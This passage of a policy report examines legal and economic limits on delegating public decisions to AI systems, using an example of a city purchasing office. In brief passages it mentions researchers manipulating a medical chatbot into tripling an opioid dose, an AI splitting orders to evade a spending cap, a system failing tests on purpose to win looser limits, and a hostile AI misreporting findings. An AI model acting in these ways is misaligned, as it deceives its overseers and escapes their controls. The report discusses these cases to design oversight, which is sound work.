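Informal arrangements can break the rule too. Cornerstone Barristers cite a 1994 case in which councillors and officers in the London borough of Tower Hamlets had been making housing decisions in a group that wasn't a proper committee. The judge called this "a grave abuse of power", because such a group had no duty to let the public see its agenda or minutes.

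The rule has two main exceptions. First, a statute may let the holder of a power appoint a deputy. English councils, for example, can pass most of their functions to a committee or an officer under the Local Government Act 1972. The second exception covers government departments and is named after *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a company objected that an official, not the minister, had requisitioned its factory. The court upheld the requisition because no minister could personally take every decision the department makes. As Illingworth explains, the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so in law the minister has not delegated anything.

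The *Carltona* principle doesn't cover every decision. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain the Irish republican Gerry Adams without trial. *Held to account* (Parpworth, 2020) sets out the question before the UK Supreme Court, which was whether the Secretary of State had to consider the order personally. In 2020 the court held that he had to, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention.

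Even so, courts have allowed a good deal of delegation. Butler's *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government* says the rule on delegation has become permissive and questions whether it still suits algorithmic decisions.

### Why software fits neither exception

The *Carltona* principle works because the official belongs to the department. The minister can give the official instructions, start disciplinary proceedings and explain the decision to Parliament. Software can follow instructions, but it isn't a member of the department and nobody can discipline it. The exception for deputies depends on the statute's wording, and a power to appoint "an officer" doesn't obviously cover appointing a program.

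Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, warned British government lawyers in *AI and Public Law* not to assume that either exception extends to an automated system. He said a public body should first ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions this way.

A city could reply that it has delegated nothing because the system is a tool. This reply is good when fixed rules determine the answer. A tax office that programs a table of rates, for example, has already decided what each taxpayer owes. The reply is weaker when officials have discretion, because courts also stop them from "fettering" it, which means committing to a rule and refusing to consider exceptions. A city that applied one formula to every discretionary decision could fetter its discretion without delegating anything.

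Having an official approve the result doesn't always solve the problem. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal, since the wrong minister had in effect decided. Similarly, if an official approves whatever ranking an AI system produces, the system has in effect decided. Sales thinks the official needs the authority and competence to change the result, and must have considered all the relevant data. Meeting these conditions doesn't ensure that reviewers exercise their judgement in practice.

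### The *Pintarich* case

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December 2014. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January, a sum it described as including interest.

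The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

Two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) sided with the tax office. They agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant and accepted that the outcome might seem unfair. But they held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had decided only to give Pintarich more time to pay and hadn't reached any conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision for the tax office to go back on.

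Duncan Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought this approach was becoming "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter from the tax office on a matter its official was handling would pass. Kerr saw no difference between this letter and a dictated letter that a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking.

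The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). In *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, Huggins (2018) took the case as a sign that traditional doctrines may not suit automated government.

The ruling is narrower than it appears. The judges didn't have to rule on a fully automated decision, because the computer had filled in a template while a human official was still considering the request. The majority also accepted that their general statement about decisions might not apply to every issue.

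Still, their test would cause trouble if the purchasing system awarded tenders alone. Suppose the system tells the furniture maker that it has won, and the firm buys timber. If no official had reached a conclusion, the city could argue that it never made an award. A losing bidder might also have no decision to challenge.

Kerr's test is better for people who rely on official letters, because it places the risk on the body that controls the template. Although the test exposes public money to computer errors, Kerr pointed out that the law already lets officials remake some decisions that contain a serious legal error. The tax office had chosen not to use that argument.

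Legislators can avoid the problem by defining what counts as a decision. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. A city that wants to automate awards needs a similar rule, partly so that it can't later disown them.

### Germany: only where there is no discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which legislators added in the 2016–17 reforms, sets two conditions for a fully automated decision. In the German text in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an "administrative act" entirely by automatic means if:

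1. a legal provision permits it, and
2. the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

An administrative act is a binding official decision in an individual case, such as a permit or a fee notice. An authority has discretion if it can choose what to do once the facts are clear, for example whether to close a noisy bar. It has a margin of assessment if courts largely defer to its judgment on whether a legal condition is met, as when it marks an exam.

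Few decisions meet these conditions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) gives vehicle registration and broadcasting-fee notices as examples. The broadcasting rule (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*) permits fully automated notices and repeats the ban on discretion.

The test is clear, but a decision that involves no discretion can still be hard to automate. For example, a law may require an official to determine whether there is a "prevailing public interest". German lawyers treat this as a question that a court can review in full, so the official has no discretion, yet no simple program can answer it. An official may also have discretion in general but only one lawful option in a particular case. Some scholars think automation may then be lawful.

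A modern language model can write a plausible assessment of the public interest, so technical difficulty is no longer enough to justify Germany's limit. A better reason is that reasonable people could disagree about the assessment, and someone should have to defend it.

An authority that uses automatic systems must also consider facts a person has supplied that the automated process would miss. If it automates a decision without legal permission, that decision is usually unlawful but still takes effect until someone has it set aside. A court may overlook the breach if it didn't affect the outcome. But the decision may be void if it required discretion.

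German tax law is less strict. Tax offices may automate an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. Such a reason arises when the software flags a risk, the office picks the return for a random check, or the taxpayer asks for individual attention in a field on the form. This field is easy to add, and it is a useful safeguard because the taxpayer can use it before the office decides.

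Bavaria has departed further from section 35a. Its 2022 digital law drops the discretion test but requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and offer non-digital advice and hearings. A bill in the Bayerischer Landtag would amend the state's general procedure law with a single sentence permitting full automation. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg instead copied the federal conditions and the duty to consider facts the software would miss.

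The main 2026 reform, the *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), changed the rules on electronic communication and deadlines in July but kept the federal wording of section 35a. The government planned to put another bill on administrative procedure to the cabinet by the end of the year. The proposals described by the Bundesregierung (2026) include one on applications that count as approved when an authority doesn't answer in time.

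Austria would also need a new legal basis to fully automate official decisions, because its current law requires a person to approve each one. The Austrian Parliament's explanatory notes (*Erläuterungen*) to a March 2026 draft describe a plan to permit fully automated written decisions.

### Canada: more human involvement at higher stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government last revised it in June 2025. The directive covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. It doesn't bind cities, but a city could copy it.

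Before using a system, a department has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with points for each answer. The score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Share of possible points | Likely impact | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25 per cent | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system |
| II | 26 to 50 per cent | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system |
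| III | 51 to 75 per cent | High, hard to reverse and continuing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75 per cent | Very high, irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision |

Other duties increase with the level. For example, departments must arrange outside peer review from Level II upwards, and must give people fuller explanations of decisions that affect them more.

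Under the Directive, unlike section 35a, a low-stakes decision that involves some discretion could be fully automated. Discretion still raises the score, because the questionnaire includes a question about whether the system will replace human decisions that require judgement.

One weakness of the scoring is that a department can lower a system's impact score by taking precautions, such as consulting experts or testing its data for bias. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the points available for reducing risks, it may deduct 15 per cent from the impact score. A system at 55 per cent would then drop from Level III to Level II, and a person would no longer have to make the final decision. Rewarding good preparation makes sense, but testing the data doesn't make a mistaken decision easier to reverse. It would be safer to let precautions reduce the paperwork without changing who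 decides.

### The European Union: Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) starts from the person whom the decision affects. That person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between that person and the organisation;
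- EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

The word "solely" seemed to leave an easy loophole, because an organisation could have an employee approve each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would explain its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

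The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, because the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't owe an explanation because it hadn't refused the loan. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a ten-euro-a-month phone contract, the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a mathematical formula isn't enough.

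Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer relay the criticism of the *SCHUFA* judgment that it's fairly easy to check whether a person took part in a decision, but much harder to prove how far a score influenced them. This is a real drawback, but if the test were only whether a person took part, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". The office can make the score's influence easier to prove by recording how often its officials depart from the system's ranking.

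In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. It would also settle an argument about the contract exception by making clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

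The Parliament and the Council of member states were still considering the package in 2026, and the original Article 22 stays in force unless they adopt a change. The Commission's version would keep the three exceptions and the right to human intervention but make the contract exception much easier for businesses to use.

### The United Kingdom: permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026.

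An organisation no longer needs one of the EU's three exceptions for most significant automated decisions, but it still needs an ordinary legal ground for using the data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

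The British rules therefore protect people mostly after the system has decided. This suits decisions that an organisation can easily correct, such as a refused parking permit. It's less suitable when delay causes harm, as when a family loses its housing benefit and has to wait for someone to review the case.

The Act also leaves Sales's question unanswered. Data protection law governs how an organisation may use personal data, but it doesn't give a council the power to let software take a decision that a statute assigned to an officer. A British council could satisfy Articles 22A to 22D and still lose in court because it had no authority to delegate the decision.

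### An AI arbitrator for construction disputes

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes. It handles only cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. A builder and a subcontractor who disagree about an unpaid invoice could use it only if both consent.

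The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consultancy McKinsey, drawing on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. A case goes through these steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and documents.
2. The system summarises each side's position, and the parties can correct the summary.
3. The system assesses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award.

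Despite its name, the system is legally closer to a drafter than a judge, because a person makes the award. The second step is unusually good because it lets the parties catch a misreading before it affects the result. In the furniture maker's case, someone would probably have noticed that the system had read "4 weeks" as "4 months".

The human arbitrator's approval matters more here than in an ordinary court, because American courts rarely set aside an arbitration award merely because the arbitrator got the facts or the law wrong. Lower fees and faster awards would show that the service is convenient, but not that its decisions are sound. A better test would be to give the same files to arbitrators who hadn't seen the draft and compare their awards with the system's.

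### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has given an AI system more independence. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company whose system can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax certain rules for a company during a supervised trial.

The system checks the patient's identity, location and prescription history. The patient then answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. If the system finds no problem, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, and it refers uncertain cases to a doctor. The service launched at $4 a renewal.

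Several limits narrow the role:

- The system renews existing prescriptions and can't start a new treatment.
- It covers about 190 common medicines, excluding painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.
- Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone in that class.
- The company carries malpractice insurance that covers the system.

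Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in all but four of 500 urgent-care cases (99.2 per cent). This is encouraging, but urgent care is a different task from renewing a blood-pressure drug. Agreement with doctors also doesn't measure whether patients stayed well.

The 250 reviews are better evidence because they concern the actual job, but they can still miss uncommon errors. If doctors found no serious error in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a drug that thousands of people take, that could mean dozens of bad renewals, so the state should keep checking a sample after the system starts working alone.

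Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk. In 2026 researchers at the security firm Mindgard said they had led Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin. The pilot excludes that drug, which illustrates why a fixed list of permitted drugs is safer than relying on the system to refuse. But a patient could try the same trick with a drug on the list.

### Five things the designs take into account

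These rules and pilots take into account the stakes, the amount of discretion, how easily someone can reverse the decision, whether the people affected have agreed, and whether they can get a decision from a human.

| Design | Stakes | Discretion | Reversibility | Consent | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German section 35a | No set limit | Not allowed | Not part of the test | Not needed | Through ordinary objections and appeals |
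| Canadian Directive | Help set the level | Raises the score | Helps set the level | Not needed | Required at Levels III and IV |
| EU Article 22 | Must be significant for the rule to apply | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | One of three exceptions | On request under the contract and consent exceptions |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Must be significant for the rules to apply | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Mainly for sensitive data | On request |
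| AI arbitrator | One type of dispute | Allowed in the draft | Low once the award is final | Both parties | In every case |
| Utah pilot | A list of medicines | Narrow | A doctor can stop the drug, but may not be able to undo the harm | The patient chooses the service | For the early renewals and doubtful cases |

None of these factors can replace all the others. Consent is weak protection for someone with no realistic alternative, such as the owner of a small firm that depends on city contracts. A right to a human decision does little once a harm is permanent. Low stakes for each person don't help much if the same error affects 50,000 people, because losses of a few euros each may add up to a large total.

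Reversibility deserves more attention than it gets in Germany or under Article 22. An office can often make a decision reversible by waiting before acting on it. EU law already requires this for larger public contracts, where the buyer must normally wait at least ten days between announcing the winner and signing. This gives losing bidders time to object while the buyer can still change its decision at little cost.

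### The city's tender award

The answer for the city depends partly on how it scores the bids. Suppose it awards the 400-chair contract on price alone, using a published formula, so anyone can check the result. The lowest bid, the furniture maker's 48 euros a chair, gets 100 points, and a bid of 50 euros gets 96 (100 × 48 ÷ 50).

Now suppose 30 of the 100 points depend on whether the design suits a primary school. One careful official could give a chair 18 of those points, and another could give the same chair 25. The published formula adds up the scores but doesn't determine which of those two is right.

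| Design | Price alone | Price and design |
|---|---|---|
| German section 35a | The system could decide if a law permitted it | An official has to decide |
| Canadian Directive | The system could probably decide, since the stakes are low | The system could decide at Level II, but not at Level III |
| EU Article 22 | No restriction if the bidder is a company; one of the three exceptions needed if the bidder is a sole trader | The same |
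| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No restriction for a company; safeguards needed for a sole trader | The same |
| AI arbitrator's method | The system drafts the award and an official issues it, if all the bidders agree | The same |
| Utah's method | The system could decide alone after officials had reviewed an initial batch | Too open-ended for a fixed list of routine cases |

The German entry is an analogy because section 35a wouldn't directly apply to a tender award, which German lawyers generally treat as a step towards a private contract. The section's test is still useful for the office.

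In the EU, the GDPR protects human beings, not companies. If the furniture maker is a company, it has no rights under Article 22, even if its survival depends on the contract. A carpenter who trades in her own name has those rights. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, she might have them even if an official formally made the award, provided the official relied heavily on the system's score.

The city would struggle to fit the carpenter's case into the current exceptions. An official can compare five bids by hand, so automation is hardly necessary for the contract. The validity of her consent is doubtful too, because she can't win the work without giving it. The Commission's proposed change would help the city with the contract exception. Until that change takes effect, the safest basis is a law that authorises automated awards and contains safeguards. The office should offer every bidder a human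 decision, because it would be odd to treat the carpenter better than the company next door.

Even the price-only tender can require judgment. In larger EU tenders, a buyer must ask the bidder to explain a suspiciously low bid, and someone must decide whether the explanation is convincing. If another firm offers chairs at 9 euros each, the system should stop and pass the whole tender to an official.

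The city should therefore keep its official in charge of any award that includes a quality score. It could let the system award small price-only tenders if the council has the legal power to authorise this and does so in writing. The council's rule should say that the system's notice counts as the city's decision, which deals with the *Pintarich* problem. Officials should review the first 250 awards, and the office should wait ten days before signing each contract, even though EU law doesn't require a wait for purchases as small as 20,000 euros. If the furniture maker objects during those ten days, an official who hasn't seen the system's scores should compare the original bids and make the award herself.

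## Setting how much discretion to give

The legal limits on official discretion determine what the city may hand over to the system, but not how much it should. If the system may lawfully place orders, someone still has to choose how large they can be and which ones an official sees before they are placed. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly with human employees in mind. A delegate usually knows more than the person who appoints them but may want something different. Wider discretion lets the delegate use that knowledge but also lets them pursue their own aims.

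### Holmström's model of limited discretion

In *On The Theory of Delegation*, the economist Bengt Holmström looked for the best limits to place on a delegate. In his model, a principal who doesn't know the facts lets an agent who does choose from a set of permitted decisions. The principal pays no bonuses and imposes no fines, so the permitted set is the only means of control. The model suits software, which by default doesn't value money.

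*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) compares setting how much discretion to give to a judge instructing a jury. The jury assesses the evidence but may be too eager to reach some verdict, so the judge restricts the verdicts it can return.

In the simplest version, every state of the facts is equally likely, the principal's loss is the square of the error, and the agent always aims too high by the same amount. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, report that Holmström proved in 1977 that the principal then does best by permitting a single unbroken range of choices. The agent may choose anything up to a cap, which falls as the agent's bias grows.

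### Deriving a $7,000 cap

This model could produce the American purchasing office's $7,000 limit per order. Suppose the right size for an order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in units of $10,000, and only the system has the information to work it out. The system overshoots by b. The loss is the squared error, so a mistake twice as large counts four times as much.

With full discretion, every order is too large by b, so the loss is b². With no delegation, the office's best policy is to order $5,000 every time, for an average loss of 1/12.

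Now suppose the office sets a cap, c. The expected loss has two parts:

1. If the right size is below c − b, the cap makes no difference. The system overshoots by b, and these cases contribute b²(c − b).
2. If the right size is above c − b, the system orders exactly c. Adding up the squared errors from c − b to 1 gives b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

As the cap c rises, the total loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is negative when c is below 1 − b and positive when c is above it, so the best cap is 1 − b, which gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

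Suppose b is 0.3, so the system orders $3,000 too much. The last column of the table is the square root of the loss, converted to dollars.

| Arrangement | Formula | Loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | b² | 0.090 | $3,000 |
| No delegation | 1/12 | 0.083 | About $2,900 |
| Cap of $7,000 | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.054 | About $2,300 |

If the office had to choose between full discretion and none, it should not delegate. The cap is better than either option because it reduces the overshoot on many orders, while making some others too small by at most $3,000.

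The formula holds for a bias between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 the cap falls to $5,000 and the system always hits it, so the office might as well place a fixed order itself.

A condition in Ball and Gao's paper suggests a way to test a proposed cap without assuming that orders are spread evenly between nothing and $10,000, which real orders won't be. The office can take past requests, find those where the system would have reached the cap, and average the amounts the schools really needed. If the average is above the cap, the cap is too low. In the example, the system reaches the $7,000 cap whenever the right size is between $4,000 and $10,000, and the average of those sizes is $7,000.

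A cap is also unnecessary if the overshoot is a constant error, since the office could subtract $3,000 from every proposal. Subtracting won't work if the system pursues a target. A human buyer who expected the subtraction would ask for $3,000 more, and a capable AI system might do the same.

### If the bias is unknown

An office seldom knows its system's bias. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same model to an AI system whose bias is uncertain. In the model, if no possible bias is too large, the best cap is 1 − √(m² + v), where m and v are the mean and variance of the bias. Uncertainty therefore lowers the cap even if the mean stays the same.

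Suppose the overshoot is equally likely to be $1,000 or $5,000. The average is still $3,000, but the best cap drops to about $6,400, with a loss of 0.057. Keeping the $7,000 cap would give a loss of 0.058, so a slightly wrong cap makes little difference. A badly wrong estimate of the bias matters more. If the overshoot is really $5,000 every time, the loss with the $7,000 cap is 0.101, which is worse than not delegating.

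The office can't solve this by asking the system how biased it is and offering a matching cap, because a system with a large bias would gain by reporting a small one. Bergemann and colleagues show that, under the same condition, no menu of caps based on reported bias does better than a single cap.

Testing a system before capping its discretion helps if more capable systems are less biased. The office can then safely give higher scorers more discretion, because an incapable system can't fake success. If more capable systems are more biased, the office would want to give higher scorers less discretion, but a capable system could fail on purpose to get a looser cap. The office then does best with one cap for all systems.

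The problem is harder if the system might be trying to do harm. In an example from *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), a treatment works for 40 per cent of patients, and a new attribute separates them exactly from the other 60 per cent. An honest AI system would report this, but a hostile one could report that the treatment works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. That also adds up to 40 per cent of all patients, so the doctor can't detect the lie and treats the larger group instead of the smaller one.

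Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit the share of cases the system can influence. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the system's information separates 1 per cent of them from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1 per cent. A purchasing office could similarly let a new system choose suppliers for one minor product line, so that even a hostile system could affect only a small part of the budget.

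### If the bias changes or the system evades the cap

A bias that varies with the task is easier to handle, as long as the office knows the pattern. Suppose the system overshoots by $1,000 on paper and by $5,000 on laboratory equipment, and half the orders are of each kind. One cap for both would give the loss of 0.057 from the last example. Separate caps of $9,000 for paper and $5,000 for equipment reduce the loss to 0.046. The equipment cap leaves the system no real choice, so all the benefit of delegation comes from paper orders.

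If the system evades a cap by splitting its orders and spends as much as it would with full discretion, the loss returns to 0.090, which is higher than it would have been with fixed orders. A monthly cap still leaves some room for splitting orders early in the month, so the ordering software should also apply the limit to each school's request.

Anesi and Seidmann find that when there are only a few possible right answers, the principal should forbid some decisions between those answers as well as setting a cap. Suppose a school needs either 30 or 60 desks, and the system aims to order ten too many. With only a cap of 60, it would order 40 desks for a school that needs 30. If it may order only 30 or 60, it will order the right number in both cases. It will choose 30 when the school needs 30, because 30 is closer than 60 to its target of 40, and it will choose 60 when the school needs 60.

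### Formal and real authority

The office could instead let the system propose everything and have an official decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why this may give the official less control than it seems to. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a proposal may approve it because her own choice could easily be worse, and the subordinate then has real authority.

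Their model shows when it is worth handing over the formal right as well. Suppose the official's favourite purchase is worth $100 to the city, and the delegate's favourite is worth $60 on average. The official knows enough to identify her favourite 30 per cent of the time. If neither can identify a favourite, they buy nothing.

A human buyer might investigate less if the official can overrule him. Suppose he identifies the option he prefers 40 per cent of the time when the official keeps the right to decide, and 80 per cent of the time when he has it. An AI system might search equally well in both cases and identify the option it prefers 80 per cent of the time.

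| Delegate | Average value if the official keeps the right | Average value if the delegate has it |
|---|---|---|
| Human buyer | $46.80 | $54.00 |
| AI system | $63.60 | $54.00 |

The official should give the right to the human buyer but not to the AI system. Aghion and Tirole's main reason for delegating formal authority is that it encourages initiative, and software doesn't usually need this encouragement. They also point out that people may accept lower pay for a job that lets them make their own decisions, which doesn't apply to software either.

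Saving the official's time is a better reason to delegate. The table leaves out the cost of her research, which could exceed the $9.60 she gains by keeping the right to overrule the system, and almost certainly would for a $40 box of pens.

She also has less control than her formal right to decide suggests. With the AI system in the example, she makes her own choice in 30 per cent of cases and approves the system's in 56 per cent. Overload and urgent deadlines would shift more real authority to the system, because she would have less time to investigate. More authority may also shift to the system as she gets used to approving its proposals, so the office should check for this when it reviews the role.

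*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. If the system shows the official only three of the twelve bids, it has already rejected the other nine. She should be able to see all twelve and the reason for each rejection.

Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the delegate acts without approval but the principal can step in afterwards at some cost. If cancelling an order costs $200, the official should cancel only when the mistake would cost more than that. This saves her time on small errors, but it works only while she can still cancel.

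### Scales of automation

Engineers have usually described discretion as a level on a scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels for undersea robots that people control from a distance. A version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000 looks like this when applied to a purchase:

1. The official does everything without the computer's help.
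2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It places the order if the official approves.
6. It places the order unless the official stops it within a set time.
7. It places the order, then tells the official.
8. It tells her only if she asks.
9. It tells her only if it determines that she should know.
10. It decides everything and ignores her.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only for certain decisions, such as risky ones, while an observer watches and can switch the agent off. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so an office can keep a very capable system at a low level of autonomy.

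Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) describes a similar range, from an agent that proposes while a person operates to an agent that operates while a person observes.

These scales are good for describing one task. An official who hears "level 6" knows that she must act before the deadline if she wants to stop an order. They are much less useful for a whole role:

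| Task | Level on the ten-point scale | Further limit |
|---|---|---|
| Logging bids | 7 | May not delete or change a bid |
| Ordering up to $7,000 | 7 | Approved suppliers only |
| Ordering more than $7,000 | 5 | The official sees the school's original request |
| Scoring the design of a chair | 4 | The official can see every bid |
| Changing the system's own limits | 1 | None needed |

The system acts alone on two tasks and has no part in another, but a reader who saw only its average of 4.8 would think that it mostly needs approval. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens recognised this problem and rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

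A level also doesn't indicate how much is at stake. A system that may order $700 of paper and one that may order $700,000 of computers could both be at level 7. The office has to state both the level and the limit for each task.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a more theoretical reason to decide task by task. It proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect agreement with its values. But trusting it with a particular kind of decision can be rational despite considerable disagreement, if the agent knows more or has options that the principal lacks. A system that can compare 300 suppliers may find a better deal than an official who has time to call ten, even if it slightly favours well-known brands. The wider search could also turn up worse options, such as a ten-year contract that no official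 would have considered, so the office should also limit the kinds of contract the system can choose.

### How competence varies by task

AI systems can be good at one part of a job and poor at another, seemingly closely related part. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The agents succeeded an estimated 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that split its time equally between the two tasks would succeed 52 per cent of the time overall, which is far from its success rate on either one.

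Task length also matters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, for work that would take a person two to four hours, the share the agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An office that set its limits in March would have been relying on badly outdated figures by October.

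A higher success rate doesn't always justify more discretion. If tests catch bad code before anyone uses it, an agent that fails three times in four wastes time but does little damage. But an agent that misses a fault in one training run out of five could let an expensive computation fail overnight. The purchasing office should therefore record how many mistakes its system makes on each task and how many someone catches before the city pays.

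### A tested limited role in breast screening

A Swedish trial tested an AI system with a carefully limited role. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram there. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with AI-supported screening. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

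The system rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans rated 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans rated 10 went to two. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The system could remove the second reading, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, and radiologists decided which women to call back for more tests.

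Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got the all-clear, was 98.5 per cent in both groups (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), so the extra detection didn't come from calling back more healthy women.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This 12 per cent difference was not statistically significant, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no worse.

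In earlier results from the same trial, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That is about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200.

This is stronger evidence than a test of the software alone, because it measures what the radiologists and the system achieved together. For example, a radiologist who sees a low risk score might look less carefully, and the results already include any harm from that. The results don't show that the system could safely clear scans by itself, since it never had that authority in the trial.

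The purchasing office could use the same design for orders above $7,000. The system would send routine orders to one official and unusual ones to two, so a person would read every large order before it went out. To test this, the office could randomly choose half of its large orders for the usual check by two officials. It could then compare the number of mistakes that schools find after delivery, the equivalent of interval cancers, between the two halves.

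## Deciding who pays when the AI system causes harm

A spending cap limits how much a mistaken order can cost, but somebody still has to pay for the mistake. The system can't, because it owns nothing. Before the system places its first order, the office should name a payer for each kind of harm and check that the payer has the money.

Who pays also affects how careful people are. If the software company would have to pay for a 200,000-euro order of surplus chairs, it has good reason to test how its product reads quantities. If it would lose only 1,000 euros, the testing may cost more than it saves.

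In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach treats secure funding as one of the conditions the law needs to work for AI agents, at least when they handle money or create serious risks. The other conditions are ways to identify who is responsible, trace the cause of the harm and attribute authority. Good logs and published limits help meet those other conditions, but they don't provide money to compensate the people harmed.

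### Four sources of money

The user of the system is usually the easiest party to find. A city that uses an AI system chooses the system's job, sets its limits and benefits from its work, and the city can pay for harm out of taxes. But it can't repair a fault in the model, so making it pay does little to get the fault fixed. Not every user is as rich as a city, either, and a carpenter who uses an AI system to price her bids might lose her workshop over one bad error.

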